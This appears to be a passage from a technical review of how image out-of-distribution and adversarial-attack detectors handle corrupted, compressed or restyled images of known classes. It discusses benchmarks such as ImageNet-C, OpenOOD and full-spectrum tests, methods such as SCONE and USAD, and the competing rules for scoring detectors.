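The average rejection rate across all 15 corruptions was 18% at severity 3 and 38% at severity 5. The type of corruption mattered as much as its severity. Glass blur at severity 3 caused more rejections than fog at severity 5.

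Many of these rejections probably prevented errors. At severity 5, the system returned the right class for only 28% of images on average and returned only wrong classes for another 34%. Octadion and colleagues don't report how often the top class was right among the rejected images, so the number of correct answers lost is unknown. The objects may also be hard to see. *SwordBench* (2026) left out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. Severity 3 is therefore a better test of harmless changes.

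The ImageNet-OOD study does not report the false positive rate (FPR) by corruption severity for energy, ReAct, ViM or nearest neighbour at a threshold set on clean images. AUROC can't be used to infer it, because if corruption raised every score by the same amount, for known and unseen objects alike, AUROC would stay the same while the FPR at that threshold went up.

### Models trained on images and text

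CLIP and similar models learn from pictures paired with captions. They turn an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into lists of numbers and compare them. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, describe a detector that also uses phrases for the unknown, such as "an unrelated object". If sᵢ is the image's similarity to phrase i, the familiarity score is

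**exp(highest sᵢ among known classes) / Σ exp(sᵢ) over all phrases**

The detector rejects the image when this score is low. Noise can lower the score by making the image less similar to the right phrase or more similar to a phrase for the unknown. Lee and colleagues found that adding common kinds of image noise changed detection little, but rewording the phrases changed it considerably. They attribute the tolerance to noise to features that represent an image's content more than its pixels.

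Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a clearer loss of performance. They divided ImageNet's classes into known and unknown halves, putting similar classes, such as dalmatians and Great Pyrenees, in opposite halves. They then added images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and a newer set of ordinary photographs to both halves. This lowered the AUROC of all nine CLIP-based detectors by 3.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The best detector fell from 81.0% to 75.1%.

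The two findings may be compatible, since well over half of the altered images of known classes in the second test were renditions, not corrupted photographs. Neither finding includes the share of harmless images rejected at a fixed threshold.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how often sketches of known objects were rejected, using CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Their system lists the likely classes for each image, using a threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs, and can reject any image with more than five candidates. The share of sketches rejected ranged from 26% to 53% across the models and was highest for CLIP.

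With CLIP, the list of candidates included the right class for 88% of the sketches that the system accepted, or about 41% of all sketches. Without the five-candidate limit, the system accepted every sketch and the list included the right class for 86% of them, but it had 27 classes on average.

Some newer tests count such rejections as successes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes as OOD images that CLIP-based detectors should reject. A better score on that test would mean more false alarms for an operator who wants those images classified.

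Recent detectors have improved considerably on ImageNet-OOD itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 of them on a large modern network, and the best had an AUROC of 96.2%. At an FPR of 5%, it detected 81.2% of the unseen-class images. But the known-class photographs in that test were clean, so these figures don't show whether the detector would accept noisy ones.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on corrupted images, including several detectors based on CLIP. Its own method, DART, adjusts to the images it receives during use. With CLIP, DART beat the best competing detector by 2.5 percentage points of AUROC on clean images and by 12.1 points on images with the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions. Adjusting during use therefore seems to help most when images are badly corrupted. But the paper corrupted both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, and its error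 rates use thresholds set to accept 95% of the corrupted in-distribution images. A threshold set on clean images could reject far more than 5% of those corrupted images.

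## Benchmarks that require corrupted images to be accepted

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a blurred photograph of a dog, and they have proposed three rules. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, want the detector to reject any image from outside the training distribution, even if only its appearance is new (the change rule). *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts every image of a known class as harmless, however it looks (the class rule). Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, and Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices*, want the detector to reject exactly the images that the classifier gets wrong (the error rule).

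### One noisy photograph under three rules

Suppose two classifiers receive the same noisy photograph of a dog. One labels it "dog" and the other "cat".

| Rule | Classifier says "dog" | Classifier says "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Change rule | Reject | Reject |
| Class rule | Accept | Accept |
| Error rule | Accept | Reject |

The rule also affects a detector's measured performance. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 noisy dog photographs correctly, and the detector rejects 10 of those 70 and 20 of the 30 it mislabels. The detector's detection rate is 30% under the change rule, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 30% under the class rule. Under the error rule, its FPR is 14% and its detection rate is 67%.

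*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* defends the class rule on the grounds that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call an altered picture of a dog something unknown. Jaeger and colleagues object that nobody can say objectively how far a known class may change before it becomes an outlier, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

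Averly and Chao point out that the other two rules are special cases of their error rule. The change rule matches it if the classifier gets every clean image right and every altered one wrong, and the class rule matches it if the classifier gets all of both right. Real classifiers fall between these extremes. But the error rule suits some purposes poorly. For example, an operator who wants to collect pictures of new classes gains little from a detector that also rejects misclassified pictures of old ones.

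### The same results as progress and as failure

Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several visual styles. They compared softmax confidence with their own detector, DeConf-C. They reason that an ordinary classifier is overconfident because it computes class probabilities as if the image were familiar. If an image has a 0.1 chance of being familiar and a 0.09 chance of being both familiar and a dog, the classifier outputs 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for "dog". DeConf-C therefore computes each class output as a quotient, fᵢ = hᵢ/g, and uses the highest hᵢ, which should behave more like the 0.09 chance that the image is both familiar and a dog.

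The table gives the share of images rejected when each detector accepts 95% of ordinary photographs of the known classes.

| Images | Softmax | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of unseen classes | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Sketches of known classes | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| Infographics of known classes | 23.5% | 45.4% |
| Quick doodles of known classes | 21.1% | 83.1% |

DeConf-C is a large improvement under the change rule, but it is worse than softmax on every row under the class rule because it rejects more pictures of known classes and slightly fewer of unseen ones. Applying the error rule would require knowing the classifier's accuracy on the sketches and doodles.

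### Rejecting what the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao measured accuracy and rejection on altered versions of ImageNet. They set a softmax threshold to reject 5% of clean images. The table compares ResNet-50 with a large version of CLIP. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs collected in much the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a classifier confidently misclassified them.

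| Images | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: rejected | CLIP: correct | CLIP: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 6.1% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 34.3% | 59.6% | 12.6% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 36.2% | 28.4% | 87.7% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 18.5% | 70.7% | 8.8% |

ResNet-50's detector rejects far too many sketches under the class rule but too few under the error rule. It accepts 65.7% of sketches, but the classifier labels only 24.1% of all sketches correctly, so at least 41.6% are accepted and mislabeled. With CLIP, the two rules give nearly the same result for renditions, because the classifier usually labels them correctly and the detector seldom rejects them.

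The classifier's accuracy is therefore important. Averly and Chao found that when a classifier was more accurate on altered images, its right answers were also easier to separate from its wrong ones. Of the five scores they tested, softmax confidence generally separated them best, on both clean and altered images. They also recommend setting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified clean images instead of 95% of all clean images. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so this makes the detector stricter, and it catches more images from unseen classes. It also rejects more clean images, but the classifier had mislabelled most of the additional ones.

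Jaeger and colleagues measure the error rate among accepted images and average it over all possible thresholds. Suppose a detector ranks four images from most to least familiar, and the classifier gets only the third one wrong. Accepting one, two, three and then four images gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. If the detector had ranked the misclassified image last, the average would be 6.3%. A better classifier also lowers the average, so the measure reflects both the classifier and the detector.

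The next table gives this average for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the rows with unseen classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out known images that the classifier misclassifies.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 plus unseen CIFAR-100 classes | 19.2% | 18.5% |
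| Clean CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 plus unseen CIFAR-10 classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |

Mahalanobis distance is slightly better when the failures come from unseen classes, but worse when they come from corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector. With a smaller convolutional network, every detector's average was between 8.1% and 9.8%.

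Rounding can make softmax look worse than it is in such comparisons. At the usual 32-bit precision, the transformer's top probability rounded to exactly 1 for 82% of CIFAR-10 images, so the detector could not rank them. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% for separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Adding altered images to the harmless side

Full-spectrum tests apply the class rule. They keep the unseen classes of a standard test but add altered images of known classes to the images that the detector should accept. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced three of these tests:

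- **Digits.** The classifier learns MNIST's handwritten digits. The harmless side adds 26,032 photographs of house numbers and 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection, USPS.
- **Objects.** The classifier learns CIFAR-10. The harmless side adds corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes.
- **Chest X-rays.** The classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in X-rays from one collection. The harmless side adds 375 X-rays from two others, so this test includes real differences between hospitals and their machines.

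Adding the altered digits lowered softmax detection's AUROC for printed letters from 88.8% to 32.5%. At an FPR of 5%, the share of letters it caught fell from 57% to 0.03%. The test with altered digits also included 10,000 clean digits. If every image counts equally and the classifier was the same in both tests, the AUROC for letters against altered digits alone was about 17%, which means softmax usually rated an altered digit as more suspicious than a letter.

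House numbers differ greatly from MNIST's white digits on a black background, and the classifier may well misread many of them, so some of the rejections that the test penalises could have prevented errors. The tables don't show how many, because they report detection results but not the classifier's accuracy on the altered digits.

### A score that subtracts appearance

The 2022 paper also proposes a score called SEM, meant to respond only to what an image shows. It assumes that an image's features consist of a content part and a style part, and that these are independent. The probability of the features is then the product of the two parts' probabilities, and dividing by the style part leaves the content. In logarithms, with the sign reversed so that a high score is suspicious,

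**SEM(x) = ln p(style) − ln p(features)**

Both probabilities come from Gaussian mixtures, which describe the training data as a set of bell-shaped clusters. One mixture uses the last hidden layer's features, and the other uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. These statistics mostly reflect properties like contrast and texture. The numbers in the table are invented.

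| Image | ln p(features) | ln p(style) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digit | −20 | −5 | 15 |
| Noisy digit | −30 | −15 | 15 |
| Letter in the style of the training digits | −30 | −5 | 25 |
| Photograph of a texture | −40 | −25 | 15 |

Subtracting the style separates the noisy digit from the letter, which the features alone can't do. But it also makes the detector wrongly accept the texture in the last row, because the texture's strange style cancels its strange content.

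The measured AUROCs on the digits test show both effects.

| Unseen images | Softmax, standard | Softmax, full-spectrum | SEM, standard | SEM, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 88.8% | 32.5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 99.4% | 39.7% | 95.0% | 80.2% |
| Textures | 99.3% | 64.3% | 77.3% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.7% | 52.2% | 94.2% | 69.3% |

SEM has the best result in every full-spectrum column but loses 22 points on textures when all the harmless images are clean. The style part alone, which has no information about content, reached 99.8% on letters in the standard test, so a detector can do almost perfectly there without recognising any digits.

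Subtracting style accounts for only part of these results. On letters and clothing, the last-layer mixture alone averaged 87.3%, and subtracting style raised this to 88.5%. The subtraction helped more on textures and photographs, where it raised the average from 60.8% to 69.7%. The results also depend on ten extra rounds of training, which used blended pairs of images as examples of unfamiliar style. More than half of the improvement from those rounds came from the ordinary classification loss.

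On the objects test, SEM had the best average AUROC for similar unseen classes, 75.7% against 71.6% for softmax and 65.9% for energy. But an operator who chose SEM for its AUROC would get a worse detector at an FPR of 5%. At that rate, SEM caught 13% of images from similar unseen classes, while energy caught 17%. For very different images, such as digits and textures, SEM caught 10%, while Liang and colleagues' refined softmax score caught 23%.

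It did best on the X-rays. At an FPR of 5%, it detected 98% of CT scans and 86% of bone X-rays, compared with 0.2% and 3% for softmax. But its AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs was 52.5%, barely better than guessing. The paper gives no X-ray results without the added hospitals, so it is unclear how much of softmax's poor performance was due to the change of hospital.

### Full-spectrum tests on ImageNet

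OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark of about 40 methods, extended full-spectrum testing to ImageNet. The images that detectors should accept are 45,000 clean photographs, all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its corruptions and severities. The benchmark divides the images they should reject into a "near" group and a "far" group, which is easier to detect.

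The AUROC for the near group dropped by more than 10 percentage points for most detectors, four of which are shown in the table. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares features with patterns stored from the training images. MOS sorts classes into groups and trains the network to use both the groups and the classes. The middle column is calculated from the two before it, given that about 50,000 of the 95,000 harmless images are altered.

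| Detector | Near, clean only | Near, full-spectrum | Near, altered only | Far, clean only | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 50% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60% | 82.8% | – |

Results on altered images are worse than the full-spectrum average suggests. Three of the four detectors perform close to chance on them, as most detectors did on ImageNet-C in the ImageNet-OOD tests. MOS had the smallest drop of all the methods, and its lead comes entirely from altered images.

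The classifier also did poorly on these images. Its accuracy was 76.2% on clean photographs and 54.4% on the full harmless set, which implies about 35% on the altered images. The benchmark therefore requires a detector to accept roughly two misclassified altered images for every one classified correctly, so a detector that follows the error rule perfectly would score badly.

*OpenOOD v1.5* also tested features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images. A simple classifier on top of these features detected out-of-distribution images better than an ordinary supervised network of the same design, in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests. CLIP clearly improved detection only for the far group.

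### Training on altered copies

Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of its training images with their original labels. It adds work during training but none when the system is in use. The table shows its effect in the OpenOOD tests. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image, StyleAugment repaints images in other styles, DeepAugment distorts them with another network, and PixMix mixes in complex patterns. Accuracy on altered images is calculated as before, and the AUROCs are for the full-spectrum test.

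| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered | Softmax, near | SHE, near | SHE, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 35% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 83.0% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 39% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 41% | 63.5% | 68.3% | 78.9% |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 39% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| StyleAugment | 74.7% | 38% | 62.1% | 66.6% | 82.6% |

AugMix improved accuracy and detection in every column. Each of the other methods made at least one result worse. StyleAugment lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, and PixMix lowered SHE's detection of the far group by 6 points. The benefit also depends on the detector, since AugMix raised SHE's near AUROC by 8.5 points but softmax's by only 2.4.

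Augmentation reduces the overlap between altered known images and unseen ones, but even the best near result, 69.7%, leaves a lot of it.

### Training on unlabelled images from use

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, train partly on unlabelled images that the system collects while running. These are a mixture of clean and altered images of known classes and images of unseen classes. Their method, SCONE, builds on the earlier WOODS. Both methods reject an image when its energy is above zero, and train the network to reject as many of the unlabelled images as possible while still accepting nearly all the labelled training images and classifying them accurately.

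When the mixture contains altered images, WOODS tends to place the boundary just beyond the labelled images, so the altered ones fall on the side it rejects. Training then gives them high energy, which means low outputs for all classes, including the correct one, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

SCONE adds a margin by requiring nearly all labelled images to have energy below a negative number η, not just below zero. Suppose an alteration raises an image's energy by 4. Under WOODS, a labelled image might have energy −1, so its altered copy has energy 3 and the detector rejects it. Under SCONE with η at −5, a labelled image with energy −6 has an altered copy with energy −2, which the detector accepts.

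Bai and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two classes, whose outputs are D/2 and −D/2. The sign of D gives the label. If an alteration can change D by at most c, the altered image keeps its label whenever |D| > c. The energy of the labelled image is −ln(exp(D/2) + exp(−D/2)), so a sufficient margin is

**η < −ln(exp(c/2) + exp(−c/2))**

For c = 4, η must be below about −2.02. But the argument covers only labels. In this simplified case, the energy never rises above −ln 2 (about −0.69), so the detector never rejects anything.

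The first comparison of the methods used MNIST, with a mixture of 30% clean digits, 30% altered digits and 40% pictures of clothing. The detection rate is the percentage of clothing pictures flagged when 5% of clean digits are wrongly flagged.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | 97.88% | 88.10% | 99.81% |
| SCONE | 97.79% | 96.51% | 99.98% |

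The margin lowered clean accuracy by 0.09 points and raised accuracy on altered digits by 8.4 points. On altered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose much more, from 52.76% to 84.69%.

These accuracies count the classifier's label for every altered image, including any that the detector would reject, so they don't give the correct-and-accepted rate. The margin should help the detector accept altered images, but the training still pushes it to reject every image in the mixture, including altered ones. The method also needs a mixture that resembles the images it will later be used on. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) addresses data that shift over time.

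### Does better detection have to cost accuracy?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that several leading detectors had achieved their results by giving up accuracy on altered images. Some lost about 15 percentage points under even slight noise. All the existing methods they compared, including SCONE, classified altered images less accurately than an ordinary network with a softmax detector.

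They attribute this to a common way of training detectors, which shows the network images of unseen classes and rewards it for giving every class the same probability. If altered dogs resemble some of those unseen images, the network becomes unsure about the dogs too. For a softmax detector with K classes, they prove a lower limit:

**error on altered images ≥ C − √2 × √(detection loss − ln K) − 2d**

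The error here is the average cross-entropy. The detection loss measures how far predictions on unseen images are from equal probabilities, and its lowest possible value is ln K. The distance d is small when classifiers of the chosen type must behave similarly on altered and unseen images. The constant C depends on the data and the type of classifier.

Suppose the network has ten classes and, on every unseen image, gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The detection loss is 4.15, which is 1.85 above ln 10, so the middle term lowers the limit by 1.92. If training makes all ten probabilities equal, that term disappears and the limit rises by 1.92. The actual error may not rise as much, because it may already have been well above the limit. If d is large, the limit may also be too low to matter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that d is often small in practice, since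 the unseen images that are hardest to detect look much like known ones.

Their remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, lets the network learn that an image comes from an unfamiliar source without becoming unsure which class fits it best. They report that it matched the best detection results and was no less accurate on altered images than the ordinary network. But as with SCONE, this accuracy doesn't account for rejections, so a correctly labeled photo of a blurred dog counts as a success even if the detector rejects it.

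## False alarms from compression and naturally varying photographs

Researchers made most of the altered images in the previous sections by adding noise, blur or other effects to a standard test set. Everyday images also vary because people save them at different qualities and photograph the same things in different ways. Two studies from 2026 measured how detectors respond to these differences. A third study reported an impressive result for random noise, but it is unclear what the test measured.

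### A detector for altered deepfakes

In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) generated 1,002 fake faces for a competition. They used PGD to make 12 deepfake classifiers label them real instead of fake, changing each colour value by at most 2/255. They then built a detector for images altered in this way.

The attack calculates its pixel changes for the whole image, so cropping can disrupt it. Kim and colleagues had noticed that some classifiers recovered after a crop while others stayed fooled. Their detector therefore crops each image in three ways, runs the crops through eight classifiers, and records how much each crop changes each classifier's answer. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the image is an attack. The detector flags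 the image if the probability is above 50%.

In development, the random forest reached an AUROC of 98.1%, compared with 76.1% for the best single statistic, and flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fakes. Its accuracy was 93.2%, so if half the test images were attacks, it caught about 87% of them.

Kim and colleagues then ran the detector on the competition's 24,404 test images. The organisers had not said how they processed these images, so the researchers estimated each one's JPEG quality from the visible edges between compression blocks.

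| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |

The counts add up to 6,002, so the table covers only a quarter of the test set, apparently the real photographs. The detector's overall false positive rate on these images was about 27%. Images with an estimated quality below 60 made up a fifth of them but 58% of the false alarms.

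Even the rate for the best-quality images is more than 13 times the development rate. Part of that gap may come from the switch to real photographs, because the development rate covered only newly generated fakes. The low-quality images in the table may also differ from the others in source or age. A separate experiment therefore tested compression directly.

### Why compression resembled an attack

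JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually rounding the finest most heavily. This removes detail and leaves faint edges between blocks. Attacks also alter fine detail, which many deepfake classifiers use to find traces of an image generator. Cropping a compressed photograph can therefore change these classifiers' outputs in much the same way as cropping an attacked one.

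The design of the attack may have increased the resemblance. Kim and colleagues simulated JPEG compression at quality 80 at every step, so that the attack would still work after compression.

To measure the resemblance, they altered 20 real images and compared the resulting lists of 24 numbers with those of a cluster of suspected attacks. They used cosine similarity:

**cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)**

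This is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when the two are at right angles.

| Change to a real image | Similarity to suspected attacks |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.964 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.952 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.921 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.890 |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 0.826 |
| Slight blur | 0.765 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.682 |
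| Stronger blur | 0.674 |

Compressed images resembled attacks most closely, and images with the weaker noise were almost as similar. Kim and colleagues give no figure for unaltered real images, so we can't tell how much of the similarity compression and noise each caused.

Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the changes, so it can't predict the false positive rate on its own. Compression at quality 50 resembled an attack slightly less than compression at quality 70 or 80, but the lowest-quality images caused by far the most false alarms. Heavier compression probably changes the classifiers' answers by larger amounts.

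### Why weaker noise looked more like an attack

Kim and colleagues don't explain why noise of 0.02 resembled an attack more than noise of 0.05 did. One possible reason is that the similarity depends only on the pattern of the changes, not their overall size. In an invented example, an attack shifts the answers of two classifiers by 3 and 1, weak noise by 2 and 1, and strong noise by 2 and 6. Strong noise has the largest overall effect, but its similarity to the attack is only 0.60, compared with 0.99 for weak noise.

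The weaker noise is also closer to the attack in size. On a 256 × 256 colour image, the attack produces an L2 change of at most 3.5, while the two noise levels produce about 8.9 and 22. The stronger noise may hide the traces that the classifiers rely on, and so affect their answers differently. With only 20 images and no published spread, chance may also have contributed.

The experiment didn't measure how often the detector rejects noisy images. The detector might reject more of them as the noise gets stronger, because stronger noise changes an image more.

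### Attempts to tell compression from attacks

Kim and colleagues next tried Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer of two classifiers. The AUROC for separating attacks from real photographs compressed at quality 80 was 18.2% with one classifier and 7.2% with the other. The detector therefore usually scored compressed photographs as more suspicious than attacks, and a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would reject nearly all the compressed photographs.

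A detector that combined the distances from five layers of one network gave perfect results in a small trial with 100 images of each kind. The researchers then recalculated the class averages and covariances using the whole test set. This made the mean distance 6.75 times as large as in the trial, so the decision rule learned from the trial no longer worked, and the detector caught none of the 1,002 attacks. After each of five attempted repairs, it still caught at most 4.4% of them.

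Their most successful method smooths the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 square around it. The score is how much this changes a classifier's output. With a classifier called EFFORT, the AUROC was 98% for the researchers' own attacks and 81% to 89% for three other groups of attacked images. After compression at quality 80, it fell to 79% for their own attacks and 58% to 72% for the others.

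No combination of filters gave a usable score at quality 70 or below. Heavy compression seems to erase the fine detail that reveals an attack, so recalibrating the detector on compressed images would reduce false alarms but make it miss most attacks.

### Testing a batch of images together

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. A batch can reveal a consistent difference that is too small to detect in a single image. An alarm applies to the whole batch, and the operator might respond by slowing requests from its source, running a detector that uses more computation or asking a person to review the images.

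USAD combines two comparisons, both based on features from the network's last hidden layer. Variance Discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features are spread. It uses a similarity that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

**V = 1 − average similarity between different images**

**VD = (V of the reference set − V of the batch)²**

If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, VD is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. A more varied collection of ordinary photographs can change the spread, just as an attack can.

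Perturbation-based Covariance Discrepancy (PCD) compares how the features change under noise. It makes 200 noisy copies of each image, calculates the covariance matrix of their features, and compares the batch's matrices with those from the reference set. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of attacked images to be less stable because these images tend to lie near a boundary between classes.

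USAD sets its threshold by repeatedly mixing the two sets of images, splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculating the score. It raises an alarm if the score for the original split is among the highest 5%. If both sets come from the same source, all splits are equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. On batches of 50 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the false alarm rates were close to the 5% target, at 3.8% for USAD, 5.6% for PCD and 6.0% for VD.

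### New photographs of the same ten classes

CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes. Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 of these images against reference sets of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. PCD flagged 7.77% of the batches and VD flagged 9.75%. Both flagged every batch of PGD attacks with changes of up to 4/255.

The researchers then raised the thresholds to limit the alarms on CIFAR-10.1.

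| Share of CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | Attacked batches caught by PCD | Attacked batches caught by VD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |
| 3% | 99.90% | 100% |
| 5% | 99.93% | 100% |

Accepting the new photographs barely weakened attack detection in this test. Cutting VD's false alarms from 9.75% to 1% made it miss fewer than one attacked batch in a thousand. The results cover the two components separately, not the combined USAD score.

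But every image in the attacked batches was an attack, which made them easy to catch. In another test with the same attack strength, attacks made up only a fifth of each batch. At the usual threshold, VD flagged 77.8% of these batches, USAD 35.0% and PCD 6.6%, which was slightly below PCD's rate on harmless CIFAR-10.1 batches. Raising the threshold could therefore reduce detection much more when attacks are mixed with ordinary images, but Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the capped test with mixed batches.

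The near-perfect figures also come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the detector. When the attacker tried both to fool the classifier and to keep VD low, VD's detection rate for batches of 50 fell from 100% to 61.4%, even at the usual threshold.

CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild change, since its images are ordinary photographs. The test doesn't show how USAD responds to noise, blur or compression.

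### Why a test for exact equality flags harmless changes

USAD tests whether the batch and the reference set come from exactly the same distribution. Suppose the true feature spread of new photographs differs slightly from that of the reference photographs. In small samples, chance variation can hide this difference, and the threshold has to allow for that variation. As both sets grow, the variation shrinks and the threshold falls, but the true difference stays the same. Eventually the threshold falls below the difference, and the test raises an alarm almost every time.

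Zhou and colleagues prove that whenever the true spreads differ, the chance of an alarm approaches 100% as both sets grow. They present this as a guarantee that large samples will reveal attacks, but the proof doesn't depend on what causes the difference, so it applies equally to a harmless change.

A simpler test, with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose some property of an image has a standard deviation of 1, and a harmless change raises its average by 0.1. The test compares the averages of two equally large sets of images and has a 5% false alarm rate when nothing has changed.

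| Images in each set | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.063 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | over 99.9% |

The reference set and the batch both have to grow, because the chance variation depends on nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the batch size, and this can never exceed n. With 100 reference images, the alarm rate in the example would level off at about 26%, however large the batch. USAD also won't respond to a change that affects neither the feature spread nor the reaction to noise.

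For detectors that score one image at a time, the false positive rate on changed images settles at a fixed value as the calibration set grows, rather than rising towards 100%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether the two distributions are close enough, rather than exactly equal. Their capped thresholds are an informal version of this, with CIFAR-10.1 defining how much difference is acceptable. Like recalibrating a single-image detector, this approach requires examples of the harmless changes to expect. However, attacks with effects smaller than the accepted difference can go unnoticed, no matter how much data the operator collects.

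### Comparing features with rounded pixels

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare the network's features with a rounded copy of the image. Their rounding method, prime quantisation, multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops the fraction and replaces the result with a neighbouring prime. A secret setting for each pixel determines whether that prime is the one above or below. With a factor of 100, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41. A pixel value of 0.385 gives the same result because it also becomes 38 once the fraction is dropped.

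Kaul and colleagues expect an attack to move the image towards another class in feature space but to have less effect on its neighbourhood among the rounded images. The two spaces have different dimensions and scales, so the detector can't compare positions directly. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one group of points with those within another:

**GW² = lowest average of (d(x, x′) − d(y, y′))² over all ways of matching the groups**

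Here x and x′ are points in one space, and y and y′ are their matches in the other. Suppose there are two points that are 2 apart in one space, and their matches are 5 apart in the other. Comparing each point with itself and with the other point gives differences in distance of 0, 3, 3 and 0, so GW² is (0 + 9 + 9 + 0)/4 = 4.5. If the matches were also 2 apart, GW² would be zero.

The detector makes this comparison for the image's nearest neighbours and for a few cluster centres, and also compares their class labels. A support vector machine then uses the resulting six numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked.

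Kaul and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, attacks create a gap in the Gromov–Wasserstein distance that grows with the square of the largest pixel change. But they define an attack as any change within a size limit, whether or not it affects the label, so the proof seems to cover random noise too. It gives no reason to expect the detector to accept noisy images.

### An ambiguous test of Gaussian noise

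Kaul and colleagues tested the detector with Gaussian noise from CIFAR-C, the CIFAR counterpart of ImageNet-C, to check whether it responds only to attacks. They report 96.43% accuracy, 99% AUROC, a 96% detection rate and 97% precision (the share of flagged images that were real targets). They conclude that the detector doesn't mistake natural corruption for an attack.

These measures require a harmless group and a target group, and the paper doesn't specify which one contained the noisy images. The two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions:

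| Harmless group | Target group | Noisy images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Attacked images | About 3% |
| Clean images | Noisy images | About 96% |

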